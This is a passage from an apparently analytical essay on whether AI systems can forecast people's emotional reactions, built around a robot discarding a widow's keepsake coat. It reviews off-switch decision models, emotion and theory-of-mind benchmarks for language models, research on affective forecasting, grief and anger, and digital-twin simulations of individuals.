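If the person is perfectly rational, they allow the action exactly when *U* is positive, so Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly, Δ is greater than zero. For the coat, Δ is 0.98, and subtracting 0.5 for the interruption leaves 0.48. If the robot is certain about *U*, it gains nothing by asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly warns against building AI on learned models that ignore uncertainty.

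When the person makes mistakes, asking may no longer be best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They model an adult's mistakes as random errors that become rarer as more is at stake. The widow's mistake would probably be different, because she might say yes without looking up from her book, however much the coat matters to her. If she wrongly approves throwing out a keepsake with probability *ε*, asking is worth 0.48 − 4*ε*. Once *ε* passes 12%, the robot does better to leave the coat where it is.

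The robot might also have a reversible option, such as moving the coat to a spare room. Suppose this gains 0.6, because it clears the hallway but fills the spare room, and that if the coat is a keepsake, its owner loses 5 from finding the hook empty before she gets it back. Moving the coat is then worth 0.6 − 0.02 × 5, or 0.5, which is slightly better than asking. An impact measure could help here after all, because the robot could use it to identify actions that are hard to reverse, and then choose a reversible action or a question without knowing why anyone would mind.

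### Asking and imagining

People often try to understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether this makes people more accurate. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, tried to tell fake smiles from real ones and lies from the truth, and predicted which activities or products their partners would like. The researchers told some participants to adopt the other person's perspective and gave the rest no such instruction.

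In a preliminary survey of 336 people, about 68% expected that instructing people to take another person's perspective would improve accuracy. It did not do so consistently, and if anything, overall accuracy fell slightly. Participants who took the other person's perspective relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate, and they sometimes became more confident. Americans for BGU's *Don't Assume How Someone is Feeling, Just Ask* reports that spouses and friends, like strangers, failed to judge accurately this way. In a final experiment, people predicted more accurately when they first talked to the other person about the subject.

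This favours a robot that asks, and it supports the view that missing information is the main obstacle. It is not evidence against models of people in general, because participants in both groups used what they already knew about people, and the experiments tested only whether an extra effort of imagination improved on that. Most of the tasks also concerned feelings or preferences that the other person already had. The widow can tell the robot what the coat means to her now, but she would have to predict how she would feel if she lost it.

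### What the robot must know before it asks

The figure of 200 in the calculation is the robot's estimate of how badly the loss would hurt her. If the robot assumed that losing an old coat could never hurt anyone by more than 5, it would value throwing the coat out at 0.98 − 0.02 × 5, or 0.88. This is more than the 0.48 it expects from asking, so it would throw the coat out without checking with her. To know when to ask, the robot must already have a rough idea of which losses could hurt a lot, and it cannot get that from the object's price.

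Research on assistance games usually assumes this knowledge. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) includes the possible goals and their starting probabilities in the problem, and both players know those probabilities. If the robot's list omits a widow's goal of keeping her dead husband's coat, that goal starts with a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule will never raise it, whatever she does. A much longer list is less likely to have such a gap, but it could still omit the right goal.

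Asking about everything is a poor substitute. Questions about forty objects would carry a total penalty of 20 at the assumed rate, and by the thirtieth the widow might be saying yes to all of them. Asking once whether anything in the hallway is precious would carry a much smaller penalty, but she might not think of the coat, just as she didn't when she gave the order. The robot needs some model of people to choose its questions, though it can be much cruder than one that predicts her grief. It might only need to include the fact that people often treasure the belongings of someone who has died. Asking tactfully takes more understanding, because "May I throw away your husband's coat?" could itself upset her.

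The robot also cannot ask everyone its action will affect. The son who hoped to have the coat one day may live abroad, and the robot may not know that he wants it. Strangers who later hear the story are even harder to ask. The basic off-switch game has only one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effect of adding a second to future work. A manufacturer could survey the public about what household robots should never throw away, but it would have to guess which cases to include.

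Even when a machine asks the right person the right question, she can later regret her answer, because people often misjudge how they will feel. The widow might tell the robot to take the coat away while she can't bear to look at it, then want it back by spring.

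## What emotion tests of language models show

To choose its questions well, a household robot needs at least a rough idea of which losses hurt people. A language model may already have one, because people have written so much about their losses and how they felt. A good model can now name the feeling a situation would usually cause about as well as most people can. It is much less clear whether a model could predict what a particular real person will feel, mostly because of how researchers decide which answers are correct.

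### High scores on emotion tests

The first results on theory of mind were contradictory. *ToMBench* (2024), a benchmark of theory-of-mind tasks, reports that some researchers found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 remarkably good at false-belief tasks, in which a character does not know that something has changed. Others suspected a "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A model might similarly rely on accidental patterns in familiar stories. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B later scored only slightly above chance on difficult stories about beliefs found by a program called ExploreToM.

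Tests of emotional reasoning gave more favourable results. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi et al., 2024) compared the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with those of 567 people, using 1,280 scenarios that linked outcomes, appraisals and emotions. The models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. In some conditions, the models matched the most common human answer more often than the average participant did.

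In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests that psychologists use on people. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in the studies that validated the tests. The models date from about 2024, and newer ones would probably do at least as well.

A robot with this ability would expect the widow to grieve if someone told it the whole story of the coat. But Gandhi and colleagues compared the models' answers with the majority view of onlookers. Standard emotional-intelligence tests take their correct answers from emotion theory or expert judgement. The scenarios are invented, so neither standard shows what anyone in them felt.

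Matching a majority is also easier than predicting individuals. Suppose that 60% of widows would grieve over such a coat and 40% would be glad to see it go. A model that always answers "grief" would score 100% against the majority view but be right about only 60% of the widows. More generally, let *a* be the share of items on which a model matches the answer key, and *k* the share on which the key matches what the people concerned would feel. The model's accuracy about those people can be anywhere from *a* + *k* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to 1 − |*a* − *k*|. If *a* is 81% and *k* is 60%, the accuracy is between 41% and 79%. Researchers can measure *a*, but not *k* when the characters are fictional.

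### A test item and its answer

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on 480 items in both English and Chinese. In one item on predicting emotions, Lucy, 18, comes home to study while her brother Mike, 21, has classmates over. Mike accidentally plays an old home video on a large screen. It shows Lucy at ten, performing a "princess show" in a bedsheet. Lucy walks in and sees his classmates laughing and commenting on it. The model has to predict which of 62 listed emotions she feels, and the correct answer is "Shame / Embarrassment".

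Most people would probably agree with that answer, but a real Lucy might find the video as funny as everyone else does, or be furious with Mike because he has done this before. The item doesn't describe their relationship, and Lucy is fictional, so nobody can ask her how she feels. The answer key comes from psychologists, who rewrote and checked items that a GPT model had drafted.

On the 60 items of this type, GPT-5 had the best English score, 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the best Chinese score, 57%. The lowest English score was 32%. Guessing from a list of 62 options would almost never succeed, so the models have clearly learned a lot about emotions. Their answers had to match the answer key exactly, which makes these scores hard to compare with the 81% on standard tests. The models did even worse at spotting emotions that a speaker was hiding behind politeness or sarcasm, and none scored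 above 38% in English.

Some of the experts' answers are open to dispute. In one item, the best man at a wedding has seen the groom behaving promiscuously at the bachelor party, but does not know what the couple have agreed about such behavior. The day before the wedding, the bride, who is also his friend, asks him whether he has noticed anything unusual. The experts' answer is that he should advise her to postpone the ceremony if her doubts persist. A model that advised her to raise her concerns with the groom would get no marks, though many sensible people might give the same advice.

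A test can also take its correct answers from emotion theory, as Yeo and Jaidka (2025) do in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*. They adapted the split-or-steal game that Houlihan and colleagues had studied into 432 short texts about a game show, a business deal and a romantic relationship. The texts varied in how things turned out, whether the character thought it fair and who was responsible. Four fairly small models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, picked the character's main emotion from a list of six. Their answers matched the predictions of appraisal theory 52% to 58% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

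Yeo and Jaidka conclude that the models rely on shortcuts. Gemma 7B predicted strong anger whenever the text said the character felt unfairly treated, regardless of who had won what. But disagreement with the theory is only weak evidence that a model is wrong about people, because Scherer and Meuleman's classifier, using people's own ratings of real events, identified the emotion they reported only about half the time.

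### When the key is a person's own word

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which the writer named their own emotion, as in "I feel terrified", and hid the emotion word. A model had to fill the gap, and the correct answer was the writer's word.

GPT-4o found the exact word 31% of the time, and 36% when given four similar posts with their answers. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model built to fill gaps in text, reached 32% without examples. Telling models to think step by step lowered their scores on average.

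Requiring an exact match is harsh when the posts contain 251 different emotion words, since a model that answers "grateful" where the writer used "thankful" has hardly misunderstood. Shu and colleagues therefore also broke each word down into eight basic emotions and two sentiments, positive and negative. By that measure, GPT-4o matched the writer completely 39% of the time, or 44% when given examples. Some of the remaining errors were about strength, such as "angry" for "furious", a difference that would matter to a robot deciding whether to leave a coat alone.

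They then took 213 posts in which GPT-4o's answer differed from the author's even on this broader measure. Three emotion experts read each post without knowing which word came from the author. By majority vote they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. They found both equally good for 5 and reached no majority on the other 22. All three agreed on only 36% of the posts.

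If the experts' votes had been the answer key, the model would have narrowly beaten the people who wrote the posts at naming their own feelings. One explanation is that the writers chose their words carelessly and the experts picked better ones. Another is that the model and the experts share an idea of what someone in that situation ought to feel, and the writer did not fit it. The experts' reasons give some support to both. When they chose the model's word, they often said it was more specific or better fitted the definition of the emotion, but when they chose the writer's, they mostly said it fitted other details in the post.

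Even this test falls short of measuring prediction, because the writer of each post had already had the feeling and was describing it, often with plenty of hints. In one post, somebody has just won a film role. The missing word is "afraid", and the text around it includes "now am scared".

### Characters and living people

A writer who invents a character also decides which facts the reader needs. The story of Lucy mentions the bedsheet and the laughing classmates because they explain her embarrassment, and it leaves out irrelevant details such as what she had for breakfast. A robot in a real hallway has to find the few relevant facts itself. A model could therefore do very well on stories and still fail at this, as the coat robot did.

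Invented characters also tend to feel what readers expect, since an author would need to explain why a widow feels nothing. Language models learn from the same writing that teaches authors and test designers what to expect, so agreement between a model and an answer key may partly reflect this shared source. Real people can feel something unexpected without explaining it. A widow might be relieved that her husband's coat is gone and never tell anybody, or feel nothing until she finds one of his gloves in a drawer a month later.

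A correct forecast about her would be stronger evidence because it could have been wrong in ways no test designer anticipated. The high scores do support a narrower claim, that current models can identify which feelings usually follow from which events. This ability is still useful, and it might be enough to lead a robot to ask about the coat, provided the robot used it when choosing what to do.

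### Knowing a mental state and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use what they know about other people. The researchers wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

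The answer key reflects unanimous human opinion, because Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three crowdworkers agreed on every aspect of it. This eliminated about two thirds of the original 3,600 stories. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Does the character know? | What will the character do? | Was the action reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
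| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5, the newest model in the updated results, did worse on the last two questions than two older reasoning models. So the gap has not closed steadily with each new release, although later models may have narrowed it.

Scores far below 50% mean that the models repeatedly made the same mistake. The story mentioned the mould, and the models judged Mary as if she knew about it. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even though the neighbour could not have known about the snake.

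Reminding a model of its own first answer sometimes helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on predicting actions and from 25% to 84% on judging them. GPT-4o still judged only 42% of the actions correctly, even with the reminder. The models could evidently work out what a character knew, but often failed to use it when the question did not mention knowledge.

This failure could easily have led the robot to throw out the widow's coat. Suppose the coat is in one of the bags, and she walks past them on her way out. If asked, the robot might correctly answer that she doesn't know the coat is there. It might still take her walking past as permission to throw the bags out.

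Lv and colleagues found a similar gap in conversation. GPT-5 had the second-highest average on questions with fixed answers in both Chinese and English, but its replies to people in distress ranked last of nine models in Chinese and eighth in English. When told about a husband who had come home late on the couple's anniversary without a gift, it briefly acknowledged the wife's feelings and then offered a list of solutions. Kimi K2 had middling scores on the fixed-answer questions, yet its replies ranked first in English and second in Chinese.

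Gemini 2.5 Pro rated these replies, rather than people in distress. Lv and colleagues chose it partly because its ratings agreed well with those of professional counsellors. It was also one of the nine models tested, but its own replies came third in Chinese and seventh in English, so its ratings did not obviously favour them. The rankings also combine different skills. GPT-5's English replies, for example, came second on helping people cope, where a practical suggestion may matter more than warmth.

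A robot would also need to predict what people do once they feel something. *AffectWorld* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight video-generating models, using 1,498 short clips from TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Each model saw the start of a clip and generated the next few seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.24 for showing the changes that should have followed. When the scene stayed the same but the specified emotion changed, the match between emotion and behaviour fell by 48%.

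These are video generators, so the results are weak evidence about language models. Some of the failures were failures to render the scene. In a clip where a person should have cradled a teddy bear, one model produced a smile but turned the bear into something like a piece of cloth. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, generated the answer key from another model's descriptions of the clips, and two people checked a sample of 360 cases. The same two models then marked the results. Song and colleagues therefore relied on a language model's ability to infer what should follow from an emotion, and nobody asked the people in the clips what they had felt.

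### Whether the benchmarks are broken

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. Psychologists who test how well a person predicts others can assume that the person will act on those predictions, but Riemer and colleagues think this assumption fails for language models. They call the ability to predict someone's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to it functional theory of mind.

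They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. After a few rounds of "rock", anyone should play "paper" until the end. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the average number of points a player loses per round by not playing perfectly:

regret = (1/*T*) · Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of rounds, *r*\*ₜ is the reward for perfect play in round *t* and *r*ₜ is the reward the player got. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so choosing moves at random gives a regret of about 1.

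| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Actual regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move its opponent made but still played only about as well as chance. Even when Riemer and colleagues included the opponent's next move in Llama 3 70B's instructions, the model did worse than a simple program that had to learn to predict those moves.

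Game theorists could defend the random play, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept this for closed systems in which every player is an AI, but argue that language models mostly deal with people, or with AI agents that play imperfectly. They expect people to prefer a machine that adapts to them when they are mostly cooperating with it, but not when it could exploit them.

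A stronger objection is that only older models may have this problem. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained to reason like the full one, played slightly better than the simple program, but when the opponent reacted to its moves, it did badly in two of the three games that Riemer and colleagues tried. Its predictions were oddly poor, which they take as further evidence that the two abilities are separate. *Agentic Large Language Models* still treats the gap between knowing and doing as a more serious criticism of these tests than leaked test questions.

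Riemer and colleagues also concede that literal theory of mind is enough when a machine only gives advice and a person decides. If the robot told the widow's son that his mother would be heartbroken to lose the coat, he could decide whether to keep it. The benchmarks can therefore measure prediction, despite the problems with answer keys described above, but they are a poor guide to how a machine will act on its own. In the earlier scoring example, a robot that predicted the distress and gave it enough weight was certain to keep the coat, because the formula combined the two. The models playing rock, paper, scissors had the right prediction and a clear goal, but often failed to use the prediction to pursue the goal.

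### Forecasts registered before the machine acts

To test whether machines can predict feelings, researchers should have a machine record its forecast before it acts, then compare the forecast with what the affected people later report. None of the tests above does this. An AI assistant that handles email, calendars and files would be a practical place to start, since it acts many times a day and most of its mistakes are mild.

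Before each action, the assistant would list the people it expects to affect. For each person, it would give the probability that they will be upset, how strongly and with whom, both that evening and a month later. An independent organisation would store the forecasts so that nobody could change them. The people affected would then report their feelings without seeing the forecasts. These reports should come from people other than the user too, such as a friend whose invitation the assistant declined. Since people use emotion words loosely, researchers should also record what people do, such as whether they switch the assistant off.

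Researchers must not use the forecasts to choose which actions go ahead. If the assistant dropped every action that it expected to upset someone, nobody would find out whether those expectations were right. Researchers could instead exclude anything cruel or irreversible under a separate rule, fixed in advance, and choose at random from the rest. They couldn't ethically throw out a widow's coat for an experiment, so to study grief they would need events that were going to happen anyway, such as a family clearing a dead parent's house with a machine's help.

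The Brier score is a better measure of these forecasts than the percentage that are correct, which would be misleading because most actions upset nobody. If 2% of actions cause real distress, a machine that never predicts distress is right 98% of the time. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability of distress and *y* is 1 if it occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting a 2% chance gives a score of 0.0196, and a useful machine has to score lower than that.

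Suppose that 20 of 1,000 actions upset someone. The machine gives 40 of the actions a 30% chance of upsetting someone, and 12 of those 40 do. It gives the other 960 a 0.8% chance, and 8 of those do. Its Brier score is about 0.0163, only 17% better than always forecasting 2%, but the machine could have prevented 12 of the 20 upsets by asking permission for those 40 actions.

The comparison should also include a stranger who has the same information as the machine and a friend who knows the person well. If the machine only matched the stranger, it would have shown ordinary social knowledge, which would still be useful. Running the same model without the personal facts would show how much its success depended on them. Asking people about their feelings every evening might make them notice annoyances they would otherwise have forgotten, so some participants should answer only at the end. Because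 1,000 actions would contain only about 20 upsets, the study would need many users or would have to focus on the kinds of action people most often mind.

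## How well one person's grief, anger and attitudes can be forecast

People already forecast their own and each other's feelings, so a machine's forecasts have to be compared with theirs. If the robot had asked the widow how she would feel without the coat, she would have given what psychologists call an affective forecast, a prediction of future feelings. Research on such forecasts suggests that she would have been right about being upset, but less reliable about how upset she would be and for how long.

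### How people misjudge their own feelings

The error that psychologists report most often is the impact bias, a tendency to expect a feeling to be stronger or to last longer than it does. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues demonstrated it with a job interview. Applicants predicted how they would feel immediately after being turned down and ten minutes later, and then all of them were rejected. Their predictions for the first moment were accurate, but ten minutes later they felt much better than they had expected. In another study, students expected that living in a bad dormitory would make them far less happy a year later, but they turned out to be nearly as happy as the students in good ones.

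*Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* names two main causes. One is focalism, in which people picture the event and leave out everything else that will be going on. *Using emotion to guide decisions* gives the example of holidaymakers who imagine the sunset over the beach but not the sunburn or the wet, sandy clothes. The widow would probably picture the empty hook and forget that her grandchildren were coming the same week. The other is immune neglect, in which people underestimate their own ability to adapt. People find explanations for what happened to them, and an event they can explain upsets them less.

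Psychologists disagree about how large the bias is. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that much of it comes from the wording of the questions. Researchers often ask people how they will feel "in general" after an event such as an election, and later ask how they feel in general. Between 75% and 81% of participants misread the general question, apparently thinking it was about their feelings towards the event. When Levine's team made the question clear, people predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied with "The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well", and *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* still treats the matter as open.

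A robot would need to know which of these two feelings it was forecasting. By April the widow might still feel a stab of grief every time she thinks of the coat, just as she predicted, but think of it only once a week. Her forecast would then be accurate about those moments but not about how she feels over the month as a whole.

If the bias is real and fairly regular, a machine could correct for it. Suppose that widows who predict a distress of 8 for the spring average 5, with a standard deviation of 2. A robot that forecasts 8 has a mean squared error of 3² + 2², or 13, while one that forecasts 5 has an error of 4. The second robot would predict the widows' feelings better than they do, without knowing anything about them that they had not told it. The same correction will not suit everyone, though. In a study of football fans, students who usually coped with their emotions overestimated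 how bad a defeat would make them feel, while students who avoided their emotions felt much as they had predicted.

A language model may also have learned the bias. It was trained on people's writing, which contains many expectations about how losses will feel, and most of the emotion tests described earlier give it higher scores for agreeing with onlookers. I would be surprised if a model trained and tested that way predicted recovery as early as it tends to happen.

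### Grief after the death of a spouse

Most studies of bereavement begin after the death, so they cannot distinguish grief from depression that was already there. Asking people to recall their earlier feelings does not solve the problem. In one five-year study, people's current distress predicted what they remembered of their early grief at least as well as the early grief itself did. *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief* (Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues, 2002) avoided this problem by using data on 205 people collected several years before their spouse died, and again 6 and 18 months afterwards. It sorted people by how depressed they were before the death and how that changed, and found five patterns. The pattern most people think of as normal, in which depression rises and then gradually subsides, was relatively rare. The most common was resilience, meaning little depression at any point.

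*The Psychobiology of Bereavement and Health*, a review, gives the share of people who fit each of four patterns identified by Bonanno's group. The group had followed these people since before they were bereaved.

| Pattern | Depression before the death | Depression afterwards | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Low | Low | 66.3% |
| Chronic depression | High | High | 14.5% |
| Depressed, then improved | High | Falls | 10.1% |
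| Chronic grief | Low | Rises and stays high | 9.1% |

These figures give a forecaster two simple rules to beat. Predicting that nobody will be depressed in the long run would be right for about 76% of these people, while predicting that everyone will stay as they were before the death would be right for about 81%. The second rule requires knowing only whether each person was depressed before the death, but it misses everyone with chronic grief, the people a careful robot would most need to identify.

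Bonanno and colleagues also found that people who had depended heavily on others or on their spouse were more prone to chronic grief, and that those who had accepted death beforehand or believed that the world is just were more often resilient. These are differences between groups, so they don't show how often a robot would be right about one widow. They may still be a better guide than professional intuition. Bonanno and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of bereavement researchers and clinicians believed in delayed grief, where someone seems fine at first and breaks down later. In the six studies that could have detected it, at most 2.5% of people showed that pattern.

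The share of people who count as resilient depends a good deal on how researchers measure resilience. Malgaroli, Maccallum and Bonanno (2021) concede that the early studies relied on "somewhat arbitrary cut points". *Psychosocial resilience surrounding age-typical losses among older adults in Sweden* tracked life satisfaction over 25 years and found that only about 30% of people recovered well, while 46% declined and 24% never recovered. The Swedish participants were older, and life satisfaction can fall without depression, so these findings and the earlier ones may both be right. A robot would be making a serious mistake if it took "most widows are resilient" to mean that most widows stay satisfied with their lives.

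According to the same review, most resilient people still had periods of yearning and emotional pain. Domingue, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *Mental and Physical Health Sequelae of Bereavement in Older Adults*, studied 4,985 bereaved Americans and found that the effect on depression was immediate but faded within the year, while the effects on physical health and mortality persisted. All of these studies concern the death of a spouse, except the Swedish one, which covered losses typical of later life in general. Losing his coat some years later might bring back part of the first grief or might hurt for a week, and the patterns in the table are only a rough guide to which will happen.

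### Who goes on grieving

Clinicians diagnose prolonged grief disorder when grief remains distressing and disabling more than a year after a death. *Predicting Prolonged Grief Disorder Severity* (Xie, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2024) reports that it affects 10% to 20% of bereaved people and cites a meta-analysis that lists earlier depression among the strongest predictors.

Palliative care staff did little better than chance at predicting which relatives of cancer patients would develop symptoms of prolonged grief disorder, while a short questionnaire did much better. In *To Identify Relatives at Risk for Prolonged Grief Disorder Symptomatology*, Boven, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues (2025) asked staff to estimate the risk for 75 relatives close to the time of the patient's death, and had the relatives answer 12 questions about their own grief. Seven months later, they checked who had symptoms.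 They scored both forecasts by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who developed symptoms had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The staff's estimates scored 0.549 and the questionnaire scored 0.891.

This is an impressive result for twelve questions, but only six of the relatives (8%) had the symptoms. The best cut-off correctly identified all six, along with 64.7% of the relatives without symptoms. It would have flagged about 30 relatives, about 24 of whom did not develop the symptoms. Boven and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same people they tested it on, so it would probably be less accurate for new ones.

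After a bereavement, a person's early grief is the best guide to her later grief. In *Influence of loss- and restoration-oriented stressors on grief in times of COVID-19*, facts such as age and sex explained 23% of the variance in later grief, and the intensity of early grief explained another 43%. By the arithmetic used earlier for missing information, including early grief lowers the typical error from 88% to 58% of the error from guessing the average. Stress caused by the pandemic added almost nothing. These percentages describe how well the model fitted the people it was built on, and the fit is usually worse for new people.

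Machine learning has so far added less than one might hope. Xie and colleagues compared three methods and found that avoidance linked to depression was the top predictor, but they described the analysis as preliminary and gave no accuracy figure. *Discriminating Heterogeneous Trajectories of Resilience and Depression After Major Life Stressors* (Schultebraucks, Choi and colleagues, 2021) reports a more striking result, a pooled AUC of 0.88, for a neural network trained on 2,071 older Americans who had been through a bereavement, divorce, job loss or serious illness. The network predicted which of four courses each person's depression took, based on their age, type of misfortune and 21 genetic risk scores.

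That figure makes the network look better than it is. Since 79% of the participants were resilient, a program that ignored the genes and gave everybody the same four probabilities, equal to the overall shares, would have a pooled AUC of about 0.87. The average of the separate AUCs for the four courses is more informative, because the same program would score only 0.5. The network scored 0.86, which is remarkable if it holds up. But Schultebraucks and colleagues tested the network only on held-out members of the same cohort, all of European ancestry, and predicted depression after several kinds of misfortune rather than grief. *A systematic review of machine learning findings in PTSD* (Blekic, D'Hondt and colleagues, 2025) describes concerns about whether similar predictions in that related field generalise. A robot maker should want evidence that the network works on people from another country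 before relying on it with bereaved people.

### How long anger lasts

Anger is harder to forecast than grief in one respect, because people can be wrong about whether they will feel it at all. Many women predict that they would be angry if they were harassed because of their sex, but among women who actually are, far more report fear than anger.

People can also be wrong about what will end their anger. In 2008 Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert had people play a game in which everyone gained if all the players contributed money. One player urged the others to contribute and then kept his own money, and some participants had the chance to punish him. People expected revenge to make them feel better, but the participants who took it felt worse afterwards and thought about him more than those who never had the chance. The researchers suggest that punishing someone keeps people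 thinking about him, whereas people who cannot retaliate tend to decide that the matter was trivial and stop thinking about it.

Brad Bushman's 2002 experiment supports the same conclusion. He had angry students hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, and they ended up angrier than students who sat quietly. In both experiments, dwelling on the offender seems to have kept the anger going.

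A toy calculation shows why this makes forecasting difficult. Suppose the widow's anger starts at 4.6, as in the earlier table, and halves every week. After six weeks it is about 0.07. If something also reminds her of the loss each week and adds 1, her anger settles at about 2, and it would settle at the same level if it had started at 3 or at 8. In this model, the strength of her first reaction has almost no effect on how angry she is in the spring. Her anger then depends on how often something reminds her of the loss, which in turn depends on whether the robot still rolls past the hook every morning and how many letters she has to write to the manufacturer to get an apology.

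The experiments measured anger over minutes, between strangers, with small sums at stake, so they are weak evidence about a grievance that lasts for years. Somebody who has lost a keepsake may also find it harder to dismiss the loss as trivial. Still, the experiments give a reason to doubt a forecast that she will feel better after having the robot scrapped.

### Attitudes and the forecast of no change

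A lasting change of attitude is also an emotional repercussion, and the main prediction to beat when forecasting one is that nothing will change. In a 2020 paper, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested how often people's views really change, using 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The same people had answered three times between 2006 and 2014.

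Their method relies on the fact that a wavering answer and a changed mind leave different traces. If *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are a person's three answers, the expected third answer is

E[*y*₃] = *α* + *β* · [*φ* · *y*₂ + (1 − *φ*) · *y*₁].

When people have settled views but answer a little differently each time, their first two answers predict the third equally well, and *φ* is about 0.5. When people update their views and keep the new ones, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and *φ* is closer to 1. Kiley and Vaisey found that the results fitted settled views better for most questions. Much of the apparent change was temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on questions about public behaviour and prominent issues.

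People's survey answers waver considerably. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, put General Social Survey questions to 1,052 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and the respondents gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time. If the widow said in May that she trusted household robots and in June that she did not, a machine should treat the change as weak evidence that anything had happened to her.

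To beat the forecast of no change, a model has to be right about more than half of the people it names as likely to change, which is hard when few people do. But panel surveys mostly follow people to whom nothing relevant has happened. The widow has just lost her husband's coat to a machine, so the forecast of no change, though strong for her neighbours, is weaker for her. Attitudes to household robots may also be less settled than attitudes to religion or abortion, since most people have had little occasion to form them.

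A similar rule did well in the Fragile Families Challenge, the contest behind the school-grade predictions described earlier. The contest had 160 teams predict six outcomes for teenagers and their families, including eviction, material hardship and the child's grit, or perseverance. In the results, published in 2020, the best entries explained about 20% of the variance in grades and hardship and about 5% in the other outcomes. A simple model did nearly as well with four predictors, three describing the mother when the child was born and one an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. Lundberg and colleagues' interviews with the families explain some of the remaining error. The contest predates today's language models, and none of its outcomes was a feeling.

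### Simulated copies of individuals

In a new forecasting method, researchers give a language model a large amount of information about one person and have it answer questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. Park and colleagues built theirs from surveys and two-hour voice interviews with an AI interviewer. The current version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. For each person, they withheld the answers the model had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

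| What the model knew | Survey answers correct | Correlation with personality traits | Average error in economic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

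Demographic facts barely helped tell people apart on the survey, where giving everyone the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. Using interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographics and the consistency of people's own answers. In the economic games, where people made choices about real money, the extra information did not help, and no twin did better than guessing the average choice.

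Some reports of such studies quote higher figures because they divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites ratios from an earlier version of Park's study: 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for interviews plus surveys. In the current data, a program that gave everyone the most common answer would score 75% by this method.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, and compared 164 of their responses with those of their digital twins. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the twins averaged 0.748. Twins given only demographics averaged 0.746, a model given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

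The twins ranked people slightly better than demographics alone did, with an average correlation between twin and person of about 0.20, compared with 0.145. By the earlier arithmetic, a correlation of 0.20 means the typical error is still 98% of the error from guessing the average, even after correcting for any consistent bias. The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 measures.

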